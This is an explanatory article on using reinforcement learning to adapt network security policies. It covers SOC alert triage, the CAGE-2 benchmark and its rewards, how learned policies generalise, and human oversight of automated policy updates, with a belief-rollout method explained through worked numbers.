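# Reinforcement learning for adaptive security policy: self-updating defences and the case for human oversight

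## What a security policy is and how it can learn

An adaptive security policy is a set of instructions for defending a computer network, revised as the network and the attacks on it change. The instructions cover which traffic to block, which warnings to investigate and what to do about a machine that an attacker may control. People have traditionally written and revised these instructions by hand. Researchers are now trying to pass part of that work to reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. This raises two easily confused questions: whether software may act under a policy without human approval, and whether it may change the policy without that approval.

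### A day in a security operations centre

The people who apply these instructions usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. An alert is a monitoring tool's warning of a possible attack. Many alerts come from detection rules, which are standing searches of the logs. When a record of a login, a file change or a program start matches a rule's pattern, the tool raises an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) cites one SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day.

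Analysts first triage the alerts, deciding which to close and which to pass on for investigation. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the usual division of labour: tier 1 analysts do the triage, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts hunt for threats that no tool has flagged and do forensic work.

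*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes triage as recorded by two doctoral students who worked as tier 1 analysts in a university SOC during a 14-month study. The analyst looks up the reputation of an outside address named in the alert, searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted it, finds out which device held that machine's network address at the time, and then finds the device's owner. Each lookup depends on the one before and happens in a different system. Most of the time goes into copying values between browser tabs, and only a small part into judging whether the alert shows an intrusion or something harmless that happened to match a rule. The analysts put an ordinary ticket at 8 to 20 minutes and an unfamiliar one at up to an hour.

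If the evidence points to a real attack, analysts respond by containing the attacker, removing whatever the attacker left behind and restoring the affected systems. They follow a playbook, a fixed list or flowchart of steps for one type of incident. Playbooks keep the work consistent, but *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) also calls them rigid and notes that senior analysts rely on them less than beginners do. Software can run some playbooks by itself, as the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) explains. Drastic steps often need someone more senior. An organisation's leadership may hold the authority to shut down or rebuild critical services, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and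 Technology (NIST).

### Two meanings of "policy"

In everyday security work, a policy is a written document or a set of written rules. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *security policy* is a set of rules governing all security-relevant behaviour of a system and its parts. The standard example is a firewall policy, which specifies which traffic may pass between which addresses. The firewall's ruleset expresses that policy in a form the device can apply. *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (Radack, 2009) advises blocking everything that the policy does not expressly permit. Some firewalls check traffic against the rules in order and stop at the first match, so the order of the rules can change which traffic gets through.

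In RL, a policy is a mathematical function that takes what the defender has observed and returns an action. In *A System for Interactive Examination of Learned Security Policies*, Hammar and Stadler (2022) use a neural network that takes the history of measurements from the computer network and outputs a probability for each available action.

The two senses overlap. "If a server raises three alerts in a row, restore it" is a written rule and also a function from observations to actions. Anyone can read the written rule, but a neural network is a mass of numbers, so people have to try it out to discover how it behaves. Hammar and Stadler built a tool that lets a user step through an attack and see what the policy prescribes at each moment. They used it to find a case where their learned policy mistakes regular client traffic for an attacker and takes defensive action against it, for instance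 when the real attacker has been quiet for a long time.

Experts have traditionally revised policies of both kinds. Radack recommends changing firewall rules as the organisation's needs change, through a formal change-management process and with periodic reviews. For incident response, Nelson and colleagues recommend feeding lessons back into policies and procedures as soon as they are learned, because recovery from a modern incident can take months. Similarly, an engineer who decides that a threshold such as "three alerts in a row" fires too often or too late edits it.

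*Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (Long and Evans, 2026) traced 6,859 rules in two public collections across nine years and found that experts had changed the detection logic of about 56% of them at least once. Roughly a quarter to a third of the rules alternated between catching more and raising fewer false alarms, without settling. Rules for inspecting network traffic seem to get less attention. According to *How It's Made* (2026), earlier research found that most of them receive updates only to their descriptive labels, and SOCs commonly adjust a ruleset by switching rules off instead of editing them.

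Most edits that cut false alarms are exclusions, clauses that stop a rule from firing in some harmless circumstance. One rule in the public Sigma collection raises an alert when someone deletes or disables an important scheduled task in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender antivirus remove and re-create such tasks, so each upgrade triggered the rule, and in 2022 a maintainer excluded deletions by machine accounts. The fix was sensible, but nothing in the rule or the collection records when anyone should reconsider it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U counted 1,642 occasions when maintainers of the Sigma rules added exclusions and 304 when they withdrew them, and estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Maintainers add exclusions when false alarms appear, but nobody is responsible for removing them later. The manual process that RL would replace therefore also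 drifts, towards detecting less.

### Learning when the attacker is hidden

An RL problem has a few standard parts. The state is the situation as it really is, here which servers an attacker controls. The actions are the moves open to the defender, such as restoring a server from a clean image or leaving it alone. After each action the learner receives a reward, a number that tells it how well it is doing; many security papers use a cost to be minimised instead. The learner starts with a poor policy, plays through a great many simulated attacks, and adjusts the policy towards whatever led to better totals. Totals matter more than single steps, because restoring a server interrupts service now and may prevent a much larger loss later. To keep the total finite, the usual formula shrinks later costs by a discount factor α between 0 and 1:

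total cost = g₀ + αg₁ + α²g₂ + …

where g₀ is the cost of the first step, g₁ of the second, and so on. The learner looks for the policy with the lowest expected total.

*Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a cost. At every step, the defender incurs a penalty for each compromised server it leaves alone, set by the server's importance, and a penalty of 1 for each healthy server it restores. A policy therefore accumulates penalties for intrusions if it seldom restores servers and for interrupted service if it restores them at every alarm.

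The defender cannot see the state, because attackers hide and monitoring covers only part of what happens. The standard model for this problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the defender sees only clues, such as alerts, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. A single clue is a poor guide to the state, so the defender keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state, updated after every observation. The belief contains everything that past observations reveal about the present state, so the policy becomes a function from beliefs to actions.

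An exact solution can be computed only for tiny networks. A network of 8 servers, each either safe or compromised, has 2⁸ = 256 possible states, and each additional server doubles that number. CAGE-2, a simulated company network that researchers use as a benchmark, has more than 10⁴⁷ states. Practical methods therefore approximate both the belief and the policy.

### Three alerts in a row

For a single server the calculation fits on the back of an envelope. Take a server with a 10% chance of being compromised (all the numbers here are invented). At each check, the monitoring tool raises an alert with probability 0.6 if the server is compromised and 0.2 if it is healthy. If the belief before the check is b, the belief after an alert is

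0.6b / (0.6b + 0.2(1 − b)).

The calculation is easier to follow in odds. A 10% belief that the server is compromised is odds of 1 to 9, and each alert multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3. Three alerts in a row therefore raise the odds to 1 to 3, then 1 to 1, then 3 to 1. A check without an alert halves the odds, because a compromised server stays quiet with probability 0.4 and a healthy one with probability 0.8. If the policy is to restore the server once the belief passes 70%, it does so after the third alert, when the belief reaches 75%.

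Now the server gets busier. Ordinary load sets off more false alarms, and the probability of an alert from a healthy server doubles to 0.4. Each alert then multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

| Alerts in a row | Belief if the false-alert rate is 0.2 | Belief if it is 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% |

After three alerts, software that still uses the old rate will compute a 75% probability of compromise and restore the server, when the correct probability is only about 27%. Among 1,000 such servers, 100 of them compromised, three checks would produce three alerts on about 22 compromised servers under either load. They would also produce three alerts on about 7 healthy servers under the old load and about 58 under the new one. Most of the servers the policy restores would therefore be healthy, whereas before most were compromised,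 even though the attackers have done nothing new.

The starting figure of 10% matters as much as the alerts do. If it had been 1%, three alerts under the old load would have raised the belief only to about 21%. Analysts have such starting figures in mind, often unwritten. In the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues gave analysts an AI assistant that gathered evidence and drafted a verdict. It marked 40 of 108 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from a single rule about a tunnelling service (a way of making a private machine reachable from the internet). The analysts knew that students on a campus network set up such tunnels all the time, but that fact wasn't in any database the assistant could search.

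The example also treats each alert as independent evidence and assumes that the server's condition does not change between checks. Real alerts often share a cause. A Defender upgrade that removes and re-creates several tasks can trigger the same rule several times, and multiplying the odds by 3 for each alert would count one harmless event repeatedly.

Hammar and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on working machines. They ran eight virtual servers under real attacks and, partway through, started background processes on all of them, which changed the pattern of alerts. They tested a policy learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used RL algorithm that improves a neural network in small steps. Its average cost was 19.71 when conditions stayed the same and 49.71 when they changed, and it restored servers much more often after the change. Each average comes from only five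 evaluations with a wide spread, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the increase fits the arithmetic. A fixed schedule that restored servers at every fifth step cost 168.09 in both cases because it didn't depend on alerts.

### Acting, updating the model, revising the policy

Restoring the busy server, correcting the false-alert rate and changing the 70% threshold are separate jobs, and an organisation can automate any of them without the others.

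Acting under a policy was automated first. A firewall drops packets without human approval, but in the process Radack describes, only people change its rules.

Updating the model means correcting the software's description of the network, in this case by re-estimating the false-alert rate from recent logs and replacing 0.2 with 0.4. The threshold stays at 70%, but three alerts now give a belief of only 27%, so the software leaves the server alone. An organisation that requires approval for every policy change but lets the model update itself therefore allows the defence to change without approval.

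The corrected model is also slower to detect a real attacker, because each alert now carries less information and so raises the belief less. Under the new load, a compromised server needs 40 checks on average to cross the 70% line, up from about nine under the old one. Whether the organisation can tolerate an intruder for that long doesn't depend on alert rates, and if it can't, it may need to revise the policy itself.

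The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Considering only the next step, restoring is the better choice when the believed probability of an intruder, multiplied by the harm of leaving one in place, exceeds the probability that there is no intruder, multiplied by the harm of a needless restoration. A threshold of 70% suits an organisation for which a needless restoration is 7/3 times as harmful as leaving an intruder in place for one more check. If the two were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. RL also takes later steps into account, but somebody still has to decide how harmful each mistake is.

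For each of the three jobs there is a choice about where to put a person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a scale of autonomy for security work, separates two positions. With a human in the loop, the software prepares an action and carries it out only after a person approves that particular action. With a human on the loop, the software proceeds by itself within limits that people set beforehand, while a person watches, can veto or halt it, and later audits a sample of what it did. The scale describes single actions, but the same distinction carries over to changes in the model and the policy:

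| Job | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting: restore the server | An analyst approves each restoration | The software restores; an analyst watches and can stop it |
| Updating the model: change 0.2 to 0.4 | An engineer approves the new estimate before the software uses it | The new estimate takes effect; an engineer can put the old one back |
| Revising the policy: change 70% to 50% | A person approves the new threshold before it goes live | The new threshold goes live; a person can reverse it |

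*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) measures human control H and machine autonomy A on a single scale, with H = 1 − A. That can work for one job at a time, but it cannot describe a firewall, which acts fully autonomously and has no autonomy to revise its rules. The assistant in the university SOC is another mixture. It could search and read but not alter any system. Analysts made every final decision and also rewrote its standing instructions to suit themselves, and 55 of the 108 tickets ran under instructions an analyst had written.

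*Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves on-the-loop oversight for actions that are reversible and limited in their consequences. A needless restoration more or less qualifies, since the server comes back and somebody notices the outage. A threshold change is harder to classify because it is easy to reverse but affects every server it covers until someone does so. A threshold that is too low causes a string of outages that reveals the mistake, while one that is too high leaves a server unrestored and produces no event for the person on the loop to see.

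## Training a defence policy in simulation

Researchers train defence policies in simulators because a policy learning by trial and error on a working network would make mistakes that caused outages or let attackers through. Training there would also be slow. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier experiment on a few virtual machines in which one complete attack took 20 to 30 minutes. At that pace, a million practice attacks would take at least 38 years. Some organisations already let software isolate or rebuild machines automatically, but it follows playbooks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no response policy trained by reinforcement learning in production use, and almost all the evidence that one could work comes from simulators and small test networks.

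Researchers usually build a simulated network, script an attacker, decide what the defending software can observe and do, define a reward, train a policy, and test it on new simulated attacks. The CAGE-2 benchmark is the best-known example.

### The CAGE-2 network and its attackers

CAGE-2 began as a public competition. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, by the competition's organisers, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), describes a factory network divided into three subnets, sections with restricted traffic between them. The first holds five user computers. The second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's machine. The third holds three operational computers and the operational server, which the factory needs to run.

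The attacker starts with root access (full control) on one user computer, and the defender can never remove it from that machine. To spread, the attacker has to find other machines, identify the services they run, exploit a weakness in one of those services and then escalate to root access. On the operational server, it can take a final step, "impact", which disrupts the factory's work.

Two scripts play the attacker. B-line is given the network layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander starts without the layout and tries to take over every machine in one subnet before moving to the next. A third script does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a quiet network alone. Simulated users also set off false alarms.

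At each step the defender chooses one action:

| Action | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor | Looks over the whole network for suspicious activity |
| Analyse | Examines one machine closely |
| Decoy | Sets up a fake service on one machine to trap and delay the attacker |
| Remove | Clears the attacker off one machine, but fails if the attacker has root access |
| Restore | Returns one machine to a clean state, even if the attacker has root access |
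| Sleep | Does nothing |

Counting the eight kinds of decoy, the defender has 11 possible actions on each of 13 machines. Monitor and Sleep bring the total to 145. The defender sees a string of bits in which each machine has fixed positions.

### The reward for one step

Kiely and colleagues give the reward for each step as

reward = −0.1(H − 1) − S − R − 10I

where H is the number of ordinary computers on which the attacker has root access, S is the number of servers, R is 1 if the defender restored a machine and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. Subtracting 1 from H leaves out the computer that the attacker can't lose. The charge for restoring represents the disruption to normal operations, as *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) explains.

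Suppose that at the end of a step the attacker has root access on three user computers, including its starting point, and on one enterprise server, and the defender has just restored another server. The reward is −0.1(3 − 1) − 1 − 1 − 0 = −2.2. If the attacker also held the operational server and disrupted it during that step, the reward would fall by another 1 for the access and 10 for the disruption, to −13.2.

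Under these numbers, restoring a user computer carries the same penalty as leaving it in the attacker's hands for ten steps. With fewer than ten steps left, restoring it is therefore not worthwhile unless the attacker could use it to get further into the network. Restoring a server offsets its own penalty after one step. The penalty for a compromised server is the same however much the organisation depends on it, and anything the formula omits carries no penalty.

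### Training and scoring

Most entrants trained their policies with PPO. The algorithm runs a batch of simulated attacks with the current policy and estimates an "advantage" for each action taken, which is how much better or worse things went than usual from that position. It then makes the good actions more probable and the bad ones less so, within limits. Nyberg and Johnson, in *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations*, give the quantity that PPO maximises, averaged over the batch:

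min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A )

Here A is the advantage, r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is commonly 0.2. If the policy chose a successful action 10% of the time, raising that to 12% increases the objective, but raising it further adds nothing until the next batch. This keeps one lucky batch from changing the policy too much.

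The organisers ran each finished defender 1,000 times against every attacker, in episodes of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and added up the averages. Wolk and colleagues, who entered several defenders, list these totals:

| Defender | Total score |
| --- | --- |
| Does nothing | −3,112 |
| Acts at random | −2,016 |
| Follows a simple rule that only restores machines | −824 |
| Organisers' PPO baseline | −95 |
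| Wolk and colleagues' best entry (second place) | −57 |
| Winner | −55 |

Learning therefore works very well in the simulation. Wolk and colleagues also trained a defender that received no false or missing alerts and knew which attacker it faced, and it too scored −55.

The winning design used one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a third that selected which of the two to use. This works well against two known scripts, but no organisation can count on its attackers following either one.

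### When the test differs from the training

Wolk and colleagues next changed the network after training. In one test, they swapped the names of two enterprise servers that ran different operating systems. The attack path stayed the same, but their best defender's total score fell from −57 to −172. The simple restoring rule scored about the same as before. In the learned policy, the meaning of each bit was tied to a particular machine, and the policy had learned to use decoys that work only on certain operating systems.

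Wolk and colleagues point out that the most dramatic result is the least realistic, because defenders usually know what their servers run. They are less likely to know every path an attacker could take. When the researchers added paths between the user computers and the enterprise servers, the same defender scored −71, a much smaller loss.

They also altered Meander so that it could attack machines it already held. This wasted some of its turns, and it caused less damage than before against a defender that did nothing. Five of their six learned defenders nevertheless did worse against it. The best entry's average over 100 steps fell from −19.5 to −26.8, still far better than any simple rule. The altered attacker's one advantage was that it sometimes retook machines it had lost, which the defenders had never encountered in training.

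Newer experiments show the same weakness. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026), a "systematisation of knowledge" review, used MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE-2 with bugs removed. Policies trained with the defender moving first in each step scored −17.2 on average under the same order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. The policies therefore depended on the simulator's fixed turn order, which real networks don't have.

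Changing the attacker hurt performance similarly. Policies trained only against B-line scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against Meander. Training against both improved the worst case, raising the Meander score to −79.2, but lowered the B-line score to −40.2. It did not improve the average on an even mixture of the two attackers, where it scored −60.2 compared with −61.4 for B-line training, a difference well within the margin of error.

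### Eleven pitfalls

McFadden and colleagues ran these tests to illustrate a wider review of 66 prominent papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep RL (RL with neural networks) to security. Two reviewers checked every paper for 11 pitfalls across four stages of development, and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

| Stage | Pitfall | Papers with it fully | Partly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
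| Modelling | The paper leaves states, actions, rewards or transitions unclear | 4 | 35 |
| Modelling | The model does not match the security task | 17 | 6 |
| Modelling | The model ignores that the defender sees only part of the state | 20 | 20 |
| Training | The paper omits the algorithm's settings | 21 | 24 |
| Training | The paper does not examine how results vary between training runs | 38 | 6 |
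| Training | The paper does not show that learning had levelled off | 28 | 19 |
| Evaluation | The paper does not justify using RL over simpler methods | 8 | 21 |
| Evaluation | Gains may come from the set-up instead of the learned policy | 15 | 18 |
| Evaluation | The test environment is too simple | 12 | 15 |
| Deployment | The method needs things unavailable in practice | 10 | 9 |
| Deployment | The method ignores changes in attackers and systems | 23 | 13 |

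Each of the 66 papers had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. Only seven papers were about autonomous network defence. Larger groups dealt with detecting intrusions or disguising malware, so the counts describe RL in security generally. Several of the pitfalls are gaps in reporting. A paper that omits its settings may still describe a good policy, but other researchers will struggle to check it.

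Neglecting variation is more serious, because it can change which defender appears best. Rice and colleagues audited CAGE-4, a later benchmark in which a team of software agents defends a larger network. They ran one policy repeatedly on the same 100 simulated attacks, changing only the random draws it uses to pick actions. Its average score varied by up to 14.9 points, while first and second place on the leaderboard are less than 5 points apart.

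They also found a penalty that the benchmark's published reward tables don't list. The simulator discards any order given to an agent still busy with an earlier one, but it deducts a point anyway if the order was to restore a machine. Penalties for restoring made up 41% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two standard defenders. A researcher comparing two defenders' scores could easily mistake a difference in how they handle busy agents for a difference in how well they defend. When Rice and colleagues substituted an attacker that concentrated on doing damage, both standard defenders lost about six times as many points.

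### Simple and detailed rewards

The CAGE-2 reward is "dense": it gives the learner feedback on many things at almost every step. A "sparse" reward depends on only one or two outcomes. Dense rewards usually speed up learning, but they also build in the designer's guesses about how much each thing matters. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared the two kinds in MiniCAGE and in Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator, set up as a chain of 2 to 50 machines.

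The researchers trained 25 policies for each reward and configuration and ran each one through 1,000 test episodes. Policies trained on different rewards can't be compared by reward, so they counted compromised machines, including any that the attacker took and lost again within a single step, which the usual scores miss. The table gives the average number of compromised machines per step for policies trained with PPO. The Yawning Titan figures come from the version in which the defender could place decoys.

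| Reward used in training | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse: +1 while the network is secure | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Sparse: the same, and −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Sparse: only −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 |
| Dense: detailed penalties | 6.21 | 1.41 |

In Yawning Titan the worst outcome is the loss of every machine, and in MiniCAGE it is disruption of the operational server. Punishing only the worst outcome works badly, because an improving policy reaches that outcome less and less often and has nothing left to learn from. Rewarding a secure network avoids this problem, because each episode starts with the network secure or nearly so and the learner collects rewards from the beginning.

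In Yawning Titan, the two successful sparse rewards perform much better than the standard reward. In MiniCAGE, the more realistic simulator, the best sparse reward is only slightly better, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (1.24 to 1.34 for the best sparse reward, 1.31 to 1.51 for the standard one). But in the worst 5% of MiniCAGE test runs, policies trained with the standard reward had about 2.0 machines compromised per step, compared with 3.1 for the best sparse reward.

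The policies also failed in different places. Under the best sparse reward, attackers mostly stayed on user computers and gained privileged access to enterprise machines 1.3 times per episode, compared with 21.8 times under the standard reward. But they disrupted the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. Bates and colleagues consider the sparse policies better aligned with the goals of security because user computers have the fewest privileges. However, a factory that loses a day's production whenever the operational server stops might well prefer the policy trained with the standard reward.

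A similar drawback of the sparse rewards is that they don't penalise restoring machines. In MiniCAGE, policies trained on them nevertheless restored machines less often than those trained on the standard reward. In Yawning Titan, with the attacker moving first, they restored a machine at all 100 steps, compared with 81 for policies trained with detailed penalties, and few organisations would tolerate either rate.

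Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default, and tests that randomise the order of moves. Their advice suits training in a simulator, where the true state of every machine is known. On a live network, nobody can be sure that no machine is compromised, so a defence that kept learning there could not receive this reward directly. It would have to rely on alerts or analysts' reports, which may be wrong.

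### From the simulator to a live network

Many of these failures result from a mismatch between the simulator and the real network. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) divide this mismatch into two gaps in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which sets out the advice of a November 2025 workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. The "virtualisation gap" is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The "modelling gap" arises when designers turn network defence into an RL problem by choosing what the software observes, what it can do, what earns a reward and how continuous activity is divided into steps.

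The two gaps need different fixes. Predictable attackers such as B-line are part of the virtualisation gap, and better scripts would help. The dependence on who moves first is part of the modelling gap, and would remain even if every simulated machine were a perfect copy.

Hicks and colleagues advise designers to start from a specific defence problem and write down the network, the business's needs, the likely attackers and whatever is uncertain. They recommend building the smallest simulation that keeps the essential decisions, then checking that its observations and the effects of its actions match those of real software before adding detail. They don't regard the choice of RL algorithm as the main obstacle. Their advice is opinion based on experience, and nobody has yet tested it by comparing policies built with and without it. The advice, the pitfalls review and the reward experiments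 also come largely from the same group at the Alan Turing Institute in London, so they are not independent of one another.

### A test on cloud accounts

A few researchers have connected learned policies to real systems. Saqib, Yashu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Security Policy Management in Cloud Environments Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a test account on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, with two web servers and a database. Their software could block an internet address by adding a firewall rule, reduce a user's permissions, isolate a machine, open a port, turn on more logging or do nothing. The learned policy therefore changed the written security policy five to seven times a day, but the neural network behind it had finished training before the tests.

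The researchers did most of the training in a simulator they wrote, in which blocking an address stops the attack coming from it. They occasionally checked the policy in the AWS account, with people reviewing its actions early on to prevent lockouts. They replayed some attacks from two public datasets, from 2017 and 2018, and staged others, such as the misuse of stolen credentials.

The PPO version stopped 95.4% of threats and responded in 2 to 5 seconds. Fixed rules stopped 72%, and a machine-learning detector with human responders stopped 85% and took 5 to 15 minutes. The abstract instead reports 92% detection, against 82% for fixed rules, and a 58% cut in response time. In the results table, detection is 96% against 80%, and the drop from minutes to seconds is a cut of more than 98%. Saqib and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and they don't report the number of attacks or a margin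 of error.

The comparison is also weak. Neither alternative could respond automatically, so the difference in speed is evidence for the benefit of automation but little evidence for the benefit of learning. A short script that blocked every address flagged by Amazon's own threat detector would also act within seconds, but the researchers didn't test one. The experiment shows that an RL policy can operate real cloud controls on three servers, within guardrails, without locking anyone out. Saqib and colleagues write that production use would need robust rollback and partial human oversight, and they leave trials lasting months to future work.

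### A learned policy that advises language models

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses RL for a narrower task in the SOC, choosing what to investigate. A language model can't process the login records of tens of thousands of machines at once, so the system uses a PPO policy to make that choice and language models to explain the result.

An alert goes off when one machine makes more than 25 login attempts within 10 seconds. A neural network condenses the connections around that machine into 64 numbers. The policy uses these numbers to choose whether to stop and give a verdict or to query the endpoint-monitoring tool, the user directory, a threat-intelligence service or the firewall. It may give a verdict only after collecting evidence from two sources. One language model then writes an explanation for the analyst, and a second checks that the evidence supports it.

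The researchers tested the system on records of real network activity from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which the actions of a team of authorised attackers are labelled. On eight days of records not used in training, 91% of the events it flagged were attacks, and it caught 87% of the attacks. They say it beats earlier systems on F1, which combines the two figures, but in their own table it scores 0.89 and an earlier system, LMDetect, scores 0.92.

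The paper presents the system as a way to automate containment, but the tests cover only the investigation, not the response. The policy's five choices don't include isolating a machine, and although recorded data can show whether a verdict was right, it can't show what an attacker would have done after the defender isolated one.

The role of the human is also unclear. The abstract gives a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle that ends in human approval, but the timed stages stop when the language model finishes its explanation, before anyone has read it. According to one passage, a person must click to approve any change to the infrastructure before it happens. According to another, reversible measures such as quarantining a mailbox go ahead once the second language model has checked the reasoning, and only irreversible ones need a person's approval. An organisation installing the system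 would have to find out which description the software follows.

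## Adapting a policy when the network changes

Networks change constantly as load shifts, components break and engineers install updates. With deep RL, keeping a policy up to date usually means correcting the simulator and retraining the policy, which can take minutes or hours. Hammar and colleagues, whose eight-server test appeared earlier, propose a method that avoids retraining. They compute a rough policy once and then improve it while the defence is running. Before each action, the software uses an up-to-date model of the network to simulate the outcome of each option.

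### Estimating the belief from 50 guesses

The software first has to estimate the state of the network. Updating that estimate exactly means considering every possible change from one state to another. With eight servers there are 256 × 256 = 65,536 such changes, and CAGE-2 has far too many to list.

Hammar and colleagues use a particle filter instead. The software keeps a collection of guesses, called particles, each of which is one complete state, such as "servers 2 and 5 are compromised and the rest are healthy". Their experiments use 50. At every time step the software does three things:

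1. It moves each guess forward according to the model of how attacks spread. In the model that illustrates the method, a healthy server has a 20% chance of falling at each step, plus 20 percentage points for every compromised neighbour.
2. It compares each guess with the alerts that arrived, and gives more weight to guesses that make those alerts probable.
3. It draws 50 new guesses from the weighted collection.

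If server 2 is compromised in 10 of the 50 guesses, the belief that it is compromised is 20%. More guesses bring the estimate closer to the exact belief but take more computing. With only 50, an unlikely state can be missing from the guesses altogether. If a state has a true probability of 1% and the guesses are drawn independently, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 will match it.

### Solving a smaller problem in advance

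The lowest cost that any policy can achieve from a belief b, written J*(b), satisfies the Bellman equation:

J*(b) = min over u of [ g(b, u) + α × Σ over z of p(z | b, u) × J*(b′) ]

Here u is an action, g(b, u) is its expected cost in the present step, z is a possible set of alerts, p(z | b, u) is the probability of seeing those alerts, and b′ is the belief after seeing them. As before, α is the discount factor. The best action has the lowest sum of immediate cost and discounted future cost.

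There are infinitely many beliefs, so no computer can solve the equation for each one. Hammar and colleagues shrink the problem by "belief aggregation". They can merge states, for example by recording only whether any server in a zone is compromised. They then choose a limited set of beliefs and round every belief to the nearest one in the set.

For the eight-server testbed, they kept all 256 states but restricted every probability to 0, ½ or 1. That leaves 32,896 beliefs. In 256 of them the defender is certain of the state, and in the other 32,640 it considers two states equally likely. Solving the equation on this set took 17 minutes and produced a "base policy" and an estimated cost for each belief.

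The error in these estimates is at most ε/(1 − α), where ε is the largest difference in true optimal cost between two beliefs that round to the same one. Merging beliefs therefore adds little error if their optimal costs are similar.

### Looking ahead before each action

Rollout improves the base policy one decision at a time. For each action available now, the software works out what would follow if the base policy made every later decision. It then picks

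the u that minimises g(b, u) + α × Σ over z of p(z | b, u) × J_base(b′)

This is the Bellman equation with the base policy's cost, J_base, in place of the unknown J*. In the most thorough version, the software estimates J_base by running 20 simulations of 20 steps each and adding the precomputed estimate of the cost after that. It then carries out the chosen action, observes the next alerts, updates the belief and repeats the process. It can also optimise the next two decisions before following the base policy.

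An example with a single server shows the effect (the numbers are again invented). Suppose the base policy never restores anything and no new break-ins occur. The penalty is 1 for every check at which an intruder is present and 2 for a needless restoration. Restoring a compromised server carries no penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty for an intruder who stays forever is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

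In the earlier example, a server had a 10% chance of compromise, and one alert under the old load raised the belief to 25%. At that belief, the expected cost is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 for waiting and 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 for restoring, so rollout restores the server, although the base policy never would. A defender that considered only the next check would wait, because the expected cost of an intruder over that check is only 0.25.

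Under the heavier load, one alert raises the belief only to 14%. The loss is now 1.43 for waiting and 1.71 for restoring, so rollout leaves the server alone. Changing the model's false-alert rate from 0.2 to 0.4 reversed the decision without anyone editing the policy or retraining anything.

### What the guarantee promises

Hammar and colleagues state two results about rollout. The first is that if the software knows the base policy's cost exactly, rollout never makes matters worse:

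J_rollout(b) ≤ J_base(b) for every belief b

The second limits how far rollout can fall short of the best possible policy:

largest gap between J_rollout and J* ≤ 2α^ℓ/(1 − α) × largest gap between the estimate of J_base and J*

where ℓ is the number of steps of lookahead. With α = 0.9, the factor in front is 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18 for one step and 2 × 0.81/0.1 = 16.2 for two. An error in the estimate could therefore grow eighteenfold, and a second step of lookahead barely helps.

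The experiments use α = 0.99, which makes the factors 198 and 196. If an estimate is off by 1, the resulting policy is guaranteed only to be within 198 of the best. For comparison, restoring servers on a fixed schedule has a cost of 168. The factor drops below 1 only when the lookahead reaches 528 steps. The experiments look ahead at most two steps because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step.

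Rollout usually does much better than this bound suggests. Bertsekas, who helped develop the method, has shown that it amounts to one step of Newton's method applied to the Bellman equation. Newton's method, which solves equations by successive approximation, improves very quickly from a good starting point, but nobody can tell in advance whether a given base policy is good enough.

The proof of the first result requires the base policy's exact cost, but a finite number of simulations gives only an estimate. A more serious problem is that both formulas calculate costs from the model, not the real network. Suppose the false-alert rate has doubled but the model still uses the old rate. After one alert, the software computes a belief of 25% and restores the server. The correct belief is 14%, at which restoring has an average cost of 1.71. The base policy of never restoring would have had an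 average cost of 1.43, so the "improved" policy is worse.

### Eight servers under a changed load

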